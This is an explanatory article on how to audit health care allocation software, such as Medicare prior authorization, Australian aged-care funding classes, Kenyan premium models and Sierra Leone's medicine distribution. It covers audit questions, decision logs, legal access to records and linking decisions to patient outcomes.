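# Auditing how AI systems allocate health care money, and what happens to the patients

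## How AI systems allocate health care money, and what an audit asks

Health insurers, ministries and care agencies now use software to help divide limited money among many patients. The software helps decide which treatments an insurer pays for, how much home help a frail person can afford, what a household owes for its health cover and which clinics get scarce medicines. An allocation system is any health care software whose output decides or influences who gets money, services or supplies, and how much. An audit examines whether such a system works as it should, which is difficult largely because "as it should" has several meanings.

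The label "AI" here covers both learned models and rules-based algorithms. A learned model gets its weights from data. Its developers feed in past cases, such as households whose spending a survey has recorded, and a fitting procedure works out how much each input, like a tiled roof, should count in order to best predict spending. In a rules-based algorithm, people write the rules themselves, assigning points for needing help in the shower, for example, and a funding class to each point total. An auditor with the rulebook and the inputs can recompute a rules-based result by hand. For a learned model, the auditor also wants the training data, because a flaw there ends up in the weights. The distinction may not matter much to patients, since either kind can be secret or wrong.

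Audits are very important in this area because the systems are often not checked before they are used. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes the argument of the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who points out that in the United States the Food and Drug Administration must test hospitals' diagnostic and treatment algorithms before they reach the market. The software insurers use to decide on coverage usually faces no such test.

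### Four kinds of allocation

The simplest kind of allocation is a decision on whether to pay for a service. Under prior authorization, a payer covers a service only if it approved the service before the patient received it. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, long used prior authorization sparingly. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, which extends the requirement to more than a dozen procedures in six states, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the steps in the pilot's founding notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). A doctor sends in the patient's records, and a private technology company checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules and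 answers with a provisional yes or a no. After a no, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, or treat the patient anyway and appeal once Medicare refuses the claim. If the doctor skips the request, the claim is reviewed before payment. The company earns a share of the spending it prevents. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS invited the companies to use tools such as AI and machine learning, so it remains unclear how much of each company's software is a learned model and how much is rules.

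Other systems set the size of a personal care budget. Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The software converts the answers into scores and uses the scores to assign one of eight funding classes, as Davy, a public policy lecturer, describes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. HealthTimes, an Australian site for health workers, puts the yearly budget at about A$10,731 in the lowest class and A$78,106 in the highest. The software is a rules-based algorithm. Its classification follows section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, and the health department insists that the tool is not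 AI. Davy thinks it raises worries about secrecy, professional judgement and accountability whether or not it is AI.

Kenya uses a learned model to set how much households pay for public health cover. More than 80 percent of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no formal tax or employment records, yet under a recent reform they owe 2.75 percent of their income. The Social Health Authority therefore estimates that income from 43 facts about the household, such as the material of the roof. The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the formula and the survey data behind it, explains that the model predicts consumption per head (strictly, its logarithm), which economists regard as steadier and easier to survey than income. The roof is therefore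 a proxy for consumption, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and consumption is in turn a proxy for income.

A fourth kind of system distributes goods or services instead of money. Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and its National Medical Supplies Agency divides the stock among clinics once a quarter. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed with the government to do this. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, forecasts how much of each product each clinic will need. An optimisation program then divides the central stock to minimise the expected shortfall. Hospitals can allocate places on a programme in a similar way. A hospital might score its patients for risk and offer the top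 scorers a nurse who follows them up at home. If the score is a forecast of cost, it uses cost as a proxy for need, and it underestimates the needs of people who have trouble getting to a doctor, because they run up small bills however ill they are.

### One decision, link by link

What happens to a patient depends on a sequence of steps: patient data, a prediction or score, a rule or threshold, human review, the release of money, and the care received. For example, an older woman in Australia might have a fall and ask for help at home.

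Her data begin with a triage call. A team leader decides whether she qualifies for an assessment and of which type, using information that may come from her, her daughter, her doctor or an interpreter. Some of the triage answers carry over automatically into the assessment form, so an error made on the call can persist unless the assessor notices it. The guide to the form, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026), runs to more than 400 pages and covers walking, washing, cooking, money, memory, mood and the state of the house. She may play down her troubles in front of a stranger. Some items are threshold questions, which determine whether the assessor goes on to a fuller test, so a problem missed at the threshold may appear in the record only as a blank. In August 2026 the department revised its guidance on how assessors should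 record whether a person's needs are already met, so two women in the same condition could in principle have different answers recorded if one was assessed before the change and the other after.

The software then turns the answers into a score. In a rules-based system, the typical error at this step is a bad weight, such as too few points for a difficulty that takes up many hours of a carer's week. In a learned model, it is a bad prediction, often caused by problems in the training data. When Chung and colleagues trained their model for the first delivery, they had at most 37 monthly figures for any one product at any one clinic. More data was missing in poorer places, where clinics lacked the staff to enter the numbers.

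Next, thresholds sort the scores into classes. The budgets of the eight Australian classes are about A$9,600 a year apart on average, so two women with nearly the same score can get quite different budgets if a boundary falls between them. A small mistake in the interview may change a budget by thousands of dollars if the score is near a boundary, but may have no effect if it is in the middle of a class. In Kenya, by contrast, the premium is a fixed share of the predicted figure, so every error in the prediction changes the bill in proportion.

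A person may then review the result. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. Under Support at Home, assessors can hardly ever make one, though Davy mentions a small set of pre-defined exceptions. EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

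Being free to override the software's proposals doesn't mean that people check them, though. Planners in Sierra Leone can change any allocation, and Chung and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.89 to 1 between the software's proposals and the staff's actual allocations. An auditor can't tell from the overlap alone whether the proposals were good or busy staff stopped checking them. The same doubt applies to the Medicare pilot, where a clinician must review every denial. Oliva asks, of a similar rule for private Medicare plans, how independent the reviewer must be for the review to be meaningful.

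Even if the woman's class is right, the money can come late. A separate algorithm gives her a priority category, and if that is too low, the correct budget may arrive after she needed it. Ordinary administration can also cause delays. In February 2026, one of the Medicare contractors had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three.

She may also get the money but not the care, because no care worker is free in her town or because she turns down help from someone she doesn't know. In Sierra Leone, the equivalent is a medicine that reaches the clinic but expires on the shelf. Even if she gets care, the outcome also depends on her heart, her eyesight and whether her daughter lives nearby, as well as on her budget. An outcome here means something like whether she falls again, goes into hospital or is still living at home in a year.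 A bad outcome therefore does not by itself show that the decision was bad.

Errors at different steps can hide each other. If the assessor overstates a patient's needs and the class boundaries are too strict, the patient may still get the right budget. An auditor who checks only the budget will miss both errors, and if someone later corrects only one, the budget will be wrong.

### Four questions for an auditor

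People who say that they have audited an allocation system may have asked any of the following.

1. Was the process proper? The auditor checks whether the agency kept to the law, decided on time, gave reasons and offered a review. This is a process audit, and it can be complete without a single fact about anyone's health.
2. Was the output accurate? The auditor compares the output with the thing it is supposed to track: the predicted income with the household's real means, or the funding class with the help the person needs.
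3. Did the system treat groups alike? The comparison is now between, say, women and men, or rural and urban households, and usually concerns how often the system errs for each.
4. Did patients do better or worse than they would have done under another way of spending the same money? This is an outcome audit. It examines what happened to patients after the decisions, and how much of it the decisions caused.

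The last question makes sense only with a comparator, another way of allocating the money that the auditor can judge the system against. In Sierra Leone the obvious one is the agency's earlier Excel tool, with the many corrections district pharmacists made by hand. In Kenya it is the old insurance fund, which informal workers could choose to join for a flat monthly fee. In Australia it is the earlier scheme with four funding levels, under which, according to the responsible minister, A$4 billion went to the wrong places. For Medicare it is payment without advance permission, and CMS chose the pilot states partly so that evaluators could compare them with other states in the same administrative regions. The choice of comparator can change the verdict. A Kenyan household whose income the model overestimates pays more than it should, but whether it pays more than before depends on the old flat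 fee, so an auditor can't find that out by testing the model's accuracy.

The words "the same money" also matter. If Australia put everyone in the top class, older people would probably do better, but that would show only that more money buys more care. With a fixed budget, money spent on one patient can't be spent on another, so an outcome audit has to count what happens to both.

A good or bad answer to one audit question does not settle the others, as the four systems above show. The Australian Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered its assessment system unreasonably, which is a finding about process. The Ombudsman did not test whether the clinical results were correct or how often people got a wrong one, so the classes might be excellent but badly explained. The evidence on the Medicare pilot is similarly limited. CMS wrote to its contractors about backlogs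 and blank decision letters, but Hanson notes that this correspondence does not establish whether any patient lost care they needed. Conversely, an agency could publish its formula, answer every letter within a week and hear every appeal, and still be applying a formula with the wrong weights.

A model can be accurate overall and still treat similar people differently, because accuracy is usually an average. When Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the Kenyan model, the model picked up real differences in wealth between households, but it was more likely to misjudge a poor family as not poor if the family had electricity. Most households with electricity are better off, and the model's weights reflect that majority. Equal treatment can also mean different things. The Australian tool applies the same rules to everyone, which is one kind of equal treatment, but Davy argues that consistency isn't fair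 when the standard is hidden and some people's needs don't fit its categories. Another standard is equal error rates, though a system could meet it by being equally inaccurate for everyone.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always help patients more, and the Sierra Leone software is designed with that in mind. A forecast affects patients only if it changes a delivery. If a clinic has a full storeroom, a poor forecast of its demand may harm nobody, but the same error at a clinic about to run out leaves patients without medicine. Chung and colleagues therefore trained their model to give more weight to the clinics likely to run short. Such a model could be less accurate than a rival across all clinics and still leave fewer people without medicine. Even a perfect prediction of who needs a treatment does no good if the treatment doesn't work.

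Even studies that compare a system with an alternative tend to measure the care patients received rather than their health. Chung and colleagues estimated that patients in the districts using the software received 19 percent more of the medicines it allocated than they otherwise would have, which makes better health likely but does not measure it. The Medicare figures are harder to interpret. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), a summary of a study in the medical journal JAMA, reports that in the pilot's first six months the use of steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. It describes these as low-value procedures that might still benefit some patients. The same fall in use could mean that the pilot saved money with little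 harm to anyone's health, if most of the people who went without would not have benefited, or that it did harm, if many of them would have.

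## The steps of an audit and the decision records it needs

Published audit methods tend to follow a similar order. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) wrote the best-known one, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, for companies checking their own products before launch. The auditors set the scope, map the people and parts involved, collect documents, run tests, and then weigh the results and decide what to change. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to clinical software in *The medical algorithmic audit*, and expected hospital staff to carry out some of the audits. Both methods are for judging a product, so an auditor of an allocation system has to add a comparator and a check against the money actually paid.

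### From scope to re-audit

A hypothetical US insurer pays for home physiotherapy after a hip replacement. It uses a machine learning model to predict how many visits each patient will need. Its software approves requests for up to that number of visits and sends requests for more to a human reviewer.

The auditor starts by writing down which decision is under audit, for which patients, and against what alternative. Here it could be the number of visits approved for everyone who got a new hip in the first half of 2026, compared with the insurer's earlier flat limit of 12. The auditor should ideally do this before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a comparison that makes the insurer look good or bad. Liu and colleagues also want a statement of intended impact at this stage. The insurer could plausibly be aiming for "the same recovery for less money" or "fewer unnecessary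 visits", and these aims need different tests.

The auditor also has to choose in advance what counts as treating groups alike, since an imperfect model usually can't meet every standard at once. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2026) gives an example with two groups, in which 20 percent and 50 percent of people have the outcome that a model predicts. Suppose the groups are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the outcome is needing extra physiotherapy, and the model flags 80 percent of those who need it and 20 percent of those who don't in each group. The error rates are then equal, but only 160 of the 320 men flagged need the extra physiotherapy, compared with 400 of the 500 women. The model is fair if the standard is equal error rates, but not if flagged men and women must be equally likely to need the treatment.

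The auditors next collect the specification, a description of the training data, and a statement of what the developers trained the model to predict. A model trained on visits the insurer paid for in the past will reproduce past refusals. Liu and colleagues give the raw training data low priority, because errors on old data reveal little about errors in use. They would usually consider a datasheet enough, meaning a written account of where the data came from and how the developers processed them. For an allocation system, a datasheet is enough only if it names the quantity the model predicts. If the developers chose cost as a proxy for need, testing the model against cost will not show that they chose the wrong quantity.

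Some of these documents may not exist. Raji and colleagues let auditors ask the product team to write them afterwards, but a description written for the auditor is weaker evidence than one written at the time. They also recommend that product teams keep a design history file, as makers of medical devices must, to record each design decision, review and change.

The auditor then lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks to decide where to spend testing time. Liu and colleagues score each possible failure for how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone would catch it. They warn against reading the scores, which only rank the risks, as a measure of safety. For the insurer, a form on which "lives alone" is often left blank might rank high, because few people would notice the effect.

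Before testing, the auditor saves a copy of the model, rules, thresholds and lookup tables as they stood on each day of the audit period. For a rules-based algorithm, a dated rulebook may be enough. If the insurer updated its model in April, the auditor treats the old and new versions as separate systems.

Reconciliation means matching logged decisions to the payment ledger, in both directions. An approval without a payment may mean that the patient never found a physiotherapist. A payment without a logged decision means that the log is incomplete or that somebody is allocating money outside the system.

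The auditor next draws a sample, and its size limits what the auditor can claim. If reviewers find no errors in 100 randomly drawn cases, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, since a system with that rate would produce a clean sample about one time in twenty (0.97^100 is roughly 0.05). Differences between small groups are harder to detect. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at one large hospital by sex, race, age and language. They calculated that detecting a difference between 20 and 50 percent would take at least 175 patients per group, and only about 65 percent of the groups defined by all four attributes were that big. For a difference between 40 and 50 percent, only 20 percent of those groups were big enough.

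A sample drawn from the log also misses people the system never considered. *Equity at the point of care* (Gao and Xie, 2026), an article on obstetric emergencies, suggests starting from serious events, such as unplanned transfers to intensive care, and checking how many were not preceded by an alert. The insurer's auditor could start from patients who returned to hospital after a fall and look for those whose surgeons never requested physiotherapy.

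The auditor begins testing by feeding the logged inputs into the frozen model and checking that it reproduces the logged outputs. If it doesn't, either the log or the copy of the model is wrong, and there is little point in continuing until the auditor knows which. Reviewers then read through the model's errors to look for something in common. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The software's overall error rate was 2.5 percent, but the auditors noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. They labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50 percent among them. Findings like this need confirmation in a large enough sample, because an auditor who checks dozens of subgroups will find a few that look bad by chance.

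The report should draw an overall conclusion from the findings. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe how the Netherlands Court of Audit does this in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The court's auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk, conclude whether the algorithm complies, and decide whether to record a shortcoming against the minister. The framework is mostly a process audit, and it covers both rules-based and learned systems. In 2022 the court applied it to nine government algorithms, and three met all the basic requirements.

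Any later change can make the findings out of date. Gao and Xie want a new audit after any change of model, threshold or workflow. By that standard, Australia's August 2026 change to the guidance for aged care assessors would require a new audit even if the scoring rules stayed the same. Liu and colleagues suggest a hard stop, a minimum level of performance agreed beforehand, below which the hospital withdraws the system at once. A payer that adopts a hard stop should also decide what will replace the system, because requests will keep arriving after it is withdrawn.

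Public auditors have their own guidance. The US Government Accountability Office published a framework in 2021 covering governance, data, performance and monitoring, and five European audit offices wrote a white paper that the INTOSAI Journal describes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The UK's National Audit Office and five partner offices have since produced a catalogue of checks for each stage of a system's life, including change control and live operation. Work from 2025 and 2026 also gives more weight to what happens after launch. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity for independent assessment throughout a system's life. Gao and Xie follow each case from the first alert until blood arrives or an operating room is available. In March 2026 twelve European audit offices completed a joint audit, which SAI Israel (2026)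 coordinated, but it covered how well governments had prepared for AI, so it provides little information about what any one system did.

### The decision log

Most of these steps depend on the decision log, which records the inputs, model version, output, human action and money released for each case. Gao and Xie call for different supporting records for each type of system. For fixed rules, the auditor needs a history of every change to a rule or threshold. For a learned model, the auditor needs version numbers, checks on missing inputs, and logs of outputs and overrides. If the software ranks people in a queue, the auditor also needs a record of the queue at the time of the decision, to see who was passed over.

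The table shows one complete record from the invented insurer, for an invented patient aged 78.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 2231, with a coded link to claims and hospital records | Match the decision to payments or later health |
| Request | 20 home visits after a hip replacement, received 3 March 2026, 09:14 | See how much the insurer refused and how long it took |
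| Inputs as the model received them | Age 78; walks 40 metres; operation on 24 February; "lives alone" blank, so the software entered "no" | Recompute the output, or tell bad data from a bad model |
| Version | Visits model 3.2; approval rules of 1 January 2026 | Tell which system produced the result |
| Raw output | 11.3 visits | Compare patients just above and below a cut-off |
| Rule applied | Round down and approve that number; refer larger requests | Tell a bad prediction from a bad rule |
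| Reviewer's screen | "11 visits suggested", with no reasons | Judge whether the display steered the reviewer |
| Human action | Physician 18 opened the case on 5 March at 10:02 and raised the number to 14 at 10:09: "lives alone, steep stairs" | Count overrides, or tell a reviewed decision from an automatic one |
| Decision and notice | 14 visits approved, 6 refused; letter with reasons sent 5 March | Check the reasons the patient received against the real ones |
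| Queue and budget | 212 requests waiting; no fixed budget | Find out who waited or went without |
| Appeal | None by 5 May | Count reversals |
| Money paid | 9 visits, $1,350 | Find approvals that never became care |

The record has to keep the inputs as they were when the model ran. Suppose someone later corrects this patient's file to show that she lives alone, and the auditor reruns the model on the corrected file and gets 14 visits. The model's output then appears to match the physician's judgment, and the original 11 looks like a glitch. With the original inputs, the auditor can see that the software filled a blank with "no", and can look for other patients with the same blank whose reviewers didn't notice it.

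The log shows that the physician spent seven minutes on the case, but not whether the physician read the notes. It also doesn't show why the insurer paid for only nine of the 14 visits. The patient may have recovered early, or no physiotherapist may have been available. To find out, the auditor needs data on what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Systems built on language models

An insurer might use a language model to read a surgeon's notes and draft an approval or a refusal. The model usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same notes can produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. National audit offices have begun to prepare for such systems, and *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms* (2025) proposes a framework for these offices that covers language models.

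The log for such a system has to include the full prompt, including both the insurer's standing instructions and the patient's notes, because a small edit to the instructions can change many decisions. It also needs the documents that the software retrieved. Many systems search a library of coverage policies and paste the relevant passages into the prompt, so a wrong refusal may come from an outdated policy that the model applied correctly. The log also needs tool calls, which are requests that the model sends to other programs, for instance to look up how many visits a patient has already had. It must include the replies as well as the requests, because after a failed lookup the model may treat the patient as someone with no history. Finally, the log should hold the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely continuation.

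Even with all this, an exact rerun may be impossible. The company that hosts the model may have changed or withdrawn it, and tiny numerical differences between computers can change a close decision. The insurer should therefore store the original output, and the auditor should run each sampled case many times if the same version is still available. If 45 of 50 runs end in approval but the patient was refused, her refusal was a matter of chance, which can't happen under fixed rules. The auditor can't rely on the model's own explanation, because it is also generated text and may not describe what led to the decision.

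### Who can demand the records

In the United States, access to decision records depends largely on who pays for the care. Private Medicare plans and their contractors must keep their records for ten years and open them to federal inspectors. Since 2024 the plans have also had to judge medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, and CMS told them that an algorithm may assist but can't decide from other patients' data alone. Since January 2026, a second CMS rule has required these plans and many others to give a specific reason for each refusal and publish yearly figures on prior authorization. These figures are totals, so patients and researchers can't use them to check individual decisions.

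Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, runs largely through contracts between states and private plans. Yang (2026), in *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*, proposes that states use those contracts to give nurse-led teams access to sample cases, the reasons for refusals, override data and outcomes by patient group. Yang estimates the cost at about $0.40 per beneficiary. The proposal is not law, but a state could put much of it into its next contract without waiting for Congress.

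A federal anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to tools that support patient care decisions. Covered organisations had to comply by May 2025, and the rule was still in force when La Cava and colleagues wrote in 2026. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A tool that uses none of these inputs is not subject to regular monitoring, even if it discriminates through a proxy such as past spending. The health department also declined to make organisations tell patients what data a tool uses. In estimating the rule's cost, the department assumed that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour, but one review of a two-variable kidney model took ten months.

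State insurance regulators work partly through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association told insurers in a December 2023 model bulletin to expect requests for documents about their AI systems, including those bought from vendors. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it. The association has since drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners about an insurer's use of AI, its governance, its high-risk models and its data. It planned to pilot the tool with a group of states in 2026.

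Some states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary and lets the state inspect the software. Texas's Senate Bill 815, in effect since September 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated system, even partly, to decide to refuse care, and lets the insurance commissioner inspect their use of such systems at any time. These laws generally don't apply to private Medicare plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, because federal law takes precedence.

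Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services and systems that price health insurance for individuals. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start of the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a points system like Australia's would probably fall outside it.

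Under the Act as adopted in 2024, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an outcome audit. If the audit checks whether a patient is still living at home after a year, the record of the decision could be deleted before the outcome is known.

### Independence and trade secrecy

An auditor needs access and independence, but it is hard to have both. Internal auditors can usually see everything, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that such auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. National audit offices are independent of the ministries they audit but have limited power to audit private insurers. The Dutch auditors hold a public body responsible for its algorithm even when a contractor built it, so outsourcing need not prevent an audit.

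The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, warned in *Algorithmic audit* that outside highly regulated sectors anyone can sell algorithm audits without proof of quality, and that an audit without agreed standards can offer only advice. The forum counted health among the regulated sectors, but health regulation often doesn't cover allocation software. In *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* (2021), Becker pointed out that this software falls outside the US definition of a medical device, and that its vendors didn't have to share development information with regulators or the hospitals that bought it. The AI Act won't require outside auditors for most of these systems either, since it lets the developers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

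Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything about their systems, but those reasons are much weaker against letting an auditor inspect a system under a duty of secrecy. If the model's weights were public, a competitor could copy years of work. Doctors who knew the exact thresholds could word their requests to meet them, which would make the scores less informative. Training data may also contain patients' records. The drawback of a confidential audit is that patients have to trust the auditor, because they can't check the work themselves.

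Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Liu and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes from black-box access, in which the auditor submits cases and receives outputs without seeing the code. A later paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), takes the opposite view. With black-box access and a good log, an auditor can recompute an allocation system's decisions and compare error rates between groups, but can't tell what the developers trained the model to predict. The vendor can disclose that in a sentence, and a competitor probably couldn't copy the model from it.

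## Which outcome data are needed

The decision log ends with the payment, so in the invented physiotherapy case it can't show whether the patient can now climb her stairs. An outcome audit has to use other records, chosen according to what the money was for. Home care is mostly meant to keep people mobile and living in their own homes, so death rates alone would be a poor test of it. A health premium that is too high may not affect anyone's health for years, but it can put a household in debt within months.

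The delays in this table are rough guides.

| Outcome | Allocation it suits | Usual source | Delay before an auditor can see it | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Urgent treatment, scarce medicines | Death register | Months for the record, often years for enough deaths to compare | Hospital records miss many deaths that happen elsewhere |
| Emergency admission | Home care, nurse follow-up | Hospital records, claims | 3 to 12 months | Also depends on how close the hospital is and whether it has beds |
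| Readmission | Rehabilitation, nursing after a hospital stay | Hospital records, claims | 30 to 90 days, plus billing time | People who die can't be readmitted, so deaths can look like success |
| Daily functioning | Home care budgets, physiotherapy | Repeat assessment, survey | 3 to 12 months | Answers may shift if they also decide funding |
| Pain | Injections, nerve stimulators, joint surgery | Patient questionnaire | Weeks to months | Many people don't reply |
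| Time to treatment | Prior authorization, waiting lists | Decision log, treatment dates | Until treatment starts | No end date for people who never start |
| Treatment abandoned | Expensive drugs, long courses of treatment | Pharmacy and clinic records | Length of the course, plus a few months | Stopping can also mean recovery, side effects or a new clinic |
| Entry to residential care | Home care budgets | Aged care payment records | 1 to 3 years | Also depends on family and on free places |
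| Debt | Premiums, refused claims | Survey, credit records | 6 months to 2 years | Loans from relatives and credit cards don't show up as medical debt |
| Lapsed cover | Premiums | Insurer's membership file | 1 to 3 months | The person may have found another insurer |

Each outcome also needs an exact definition. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* advises researchers to plan outcomes before collecting data and to give explicit criteria for labels such as "severe" or "improved". The insurer's auditor might choose "an unplanned night in any hospital within 90 days of the decision". *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, calls for researchers to report whether the people who assessed the outcome had seen the AI's output. An assessor who knows that someone received a large care budget may expect improvement.

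An audit that relies on a single outcome measure can miss harm to patients. *National perspectives of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers* looks at children with inflammatory bowel disease whose insurers delayed or refused a medicine. Of these children, 77 percent eventually got approval for the original request, so an audit that counted only final refusals would miss the time they spent without the medicine. Abandoned treatment is harder to detect because few people report it. *Hope and challenges in the diagnosis and treatment of Wilms tumor* counted 42 patients at one Chinese hospital who abandoned treatment for this childhood kidney cancer. Only 13 stopped at diagnosis and signed a refusal form, and the others dropped out partway through treatment. The odds of abandoning treatment were about five times higher for patients without insurance, though with so few cases the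 true figure could be anywhere from two to 14.

### Judging a system by its own target

An auditor shouldn't judge a system only by the quantity it was designed to optimise, such as cost. Watson and Fisher (2025) point out in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that a shorter waiting list for planned hospital care in England doesn't necessarily mean the health service is meeting more need. Software designed to shorten the list could do so by removing people who haven't been treated.

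Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, show that the choice of outcome measure can change which model looks best. They used UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. Of the people whose haemoglobin was low enough to suggest anaemia, 62 percent had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The researchers trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer people with abnormal blood values than models trained on the blood tests. In one family of anaemia models, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people with low haemoglobin at enrolment, so an auditor who used later diagnoses as the outcome would have picked it. The blood tests are also imperfect, since a single low value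 often doesn't last.

### How long to follow patients

An auditor should follow people from the date of the application or the decision, and record the start of care separately. Following them only from the start of care would leave out those who died or gave up while waiting. The separate date is needed because people who wait a long time may receive little care during the follow-up period. In Australia, the median time from applying for aged care to the start of services was 255 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Act 2024 wait times report* (2026). Someone with that wait would have had less than four months of care one year after applying.

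The date care began can be hard to find. *Technical notes* from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) explain that one set of linked home care data uses the date when the provider's funding took effect, although care probably began later.

If follow-up is long, the payer may have replaced the software by the time the results arrive. But a short study may only be able to describe the decisions, not their effects on patients. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* examined refusals of radiotherapy and concluded that longer follow-up was needed to learn whether they affected tumour control or survival.

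### Linking decisions to outcomes

Record linkage means finding the records that belong to the same person in different files. Insurance claims show the care that providers billed to the insurer. Hospital records add test results and clinical detail, a death register adds the date of death, and surveys add information about pain and daily functioning. The coded link in the decision log lets an auditor join all of these to the original decision.

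*Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes linking a Florida hospital network's records on older people with diabetes to Medicare data. The network sent its patient numbers and the matching Social Security numbers to a Medicare contractor. The contractor looked up each person's Medicare number and returned a file of anonymous pairs, which the researchers used to join the two sets of records. The network's own records contained only 68 percent of the deaths and 42 percent of the hospital stays that appeared in Medicare's data.

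Without a shared number, the auditor has to match records using names, birth dates and addresses. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* describes several approaches. Deterministic linkage applies fixed rules, such as an exact match on name and birth date. Probabilistic linkage scores how likely each pair of records is to belong to the same person and accepts pairs above a cut-off.

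False links usually make a system's effect look smaller than it is. If one link in ten attaches a random stranger's outcome to a patient, a true fall of 1 percentage point in readmissions will look like a fall of about 0.9 points. An auditor can reduce false links by raising the cut-off for accepting a match, but *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates another bias. People with distinctive details are easier to match, so a strict cut-off leaves a sample that no longer resembles the original patients.

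Missed links between patient and death records can make deaths look rarer than they are. *Risk functions with outcome measurement error* reports that, among 3,764 people with HIV, exact matching found 214 of 432 deaths, so the ten-year risk of death appeared to be 6.9 percent instead of 13.7 percent. The researchers used a smaller sample with reliable death data to correct the estimate to 13.4 percent, but its uncertainty range was about 7 to 20 percent.

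Linkage also fails more often for some groups than for others. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) notes that name matching tends to be designed around English names. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* linked mental health records in England to the census, but matched only half of the records. The match rate was lowest for young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. Reweighting the sample to correct for this barely changed the estimates of mortality, so uneven linkage doesn't always bias the result. An auditor still has to check for bias by comparing the people who matched with those who didn't.

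Even death is hard to establish from routine data in the United States. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared two health systems' records with a federal death file. Among patients known to both systems, 19,691 deaths appeared in at least one source, but all three sources agreed on only 209. Part of the reason is that patients change health systems. Of the deaths that appeared in the first system's records but not in the second's, 41 percent were of people who had stopped going to the second system and still used the first. The federal file also wrongly listed some people as dead, since about 8 percent of those it listed had a medical visit more than a year later. The National Death Index is more complete, and earlier studies found that it includes 87 to 97 percent of deaths, but researchers have to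 pay for it and can use it only for limited purposes.

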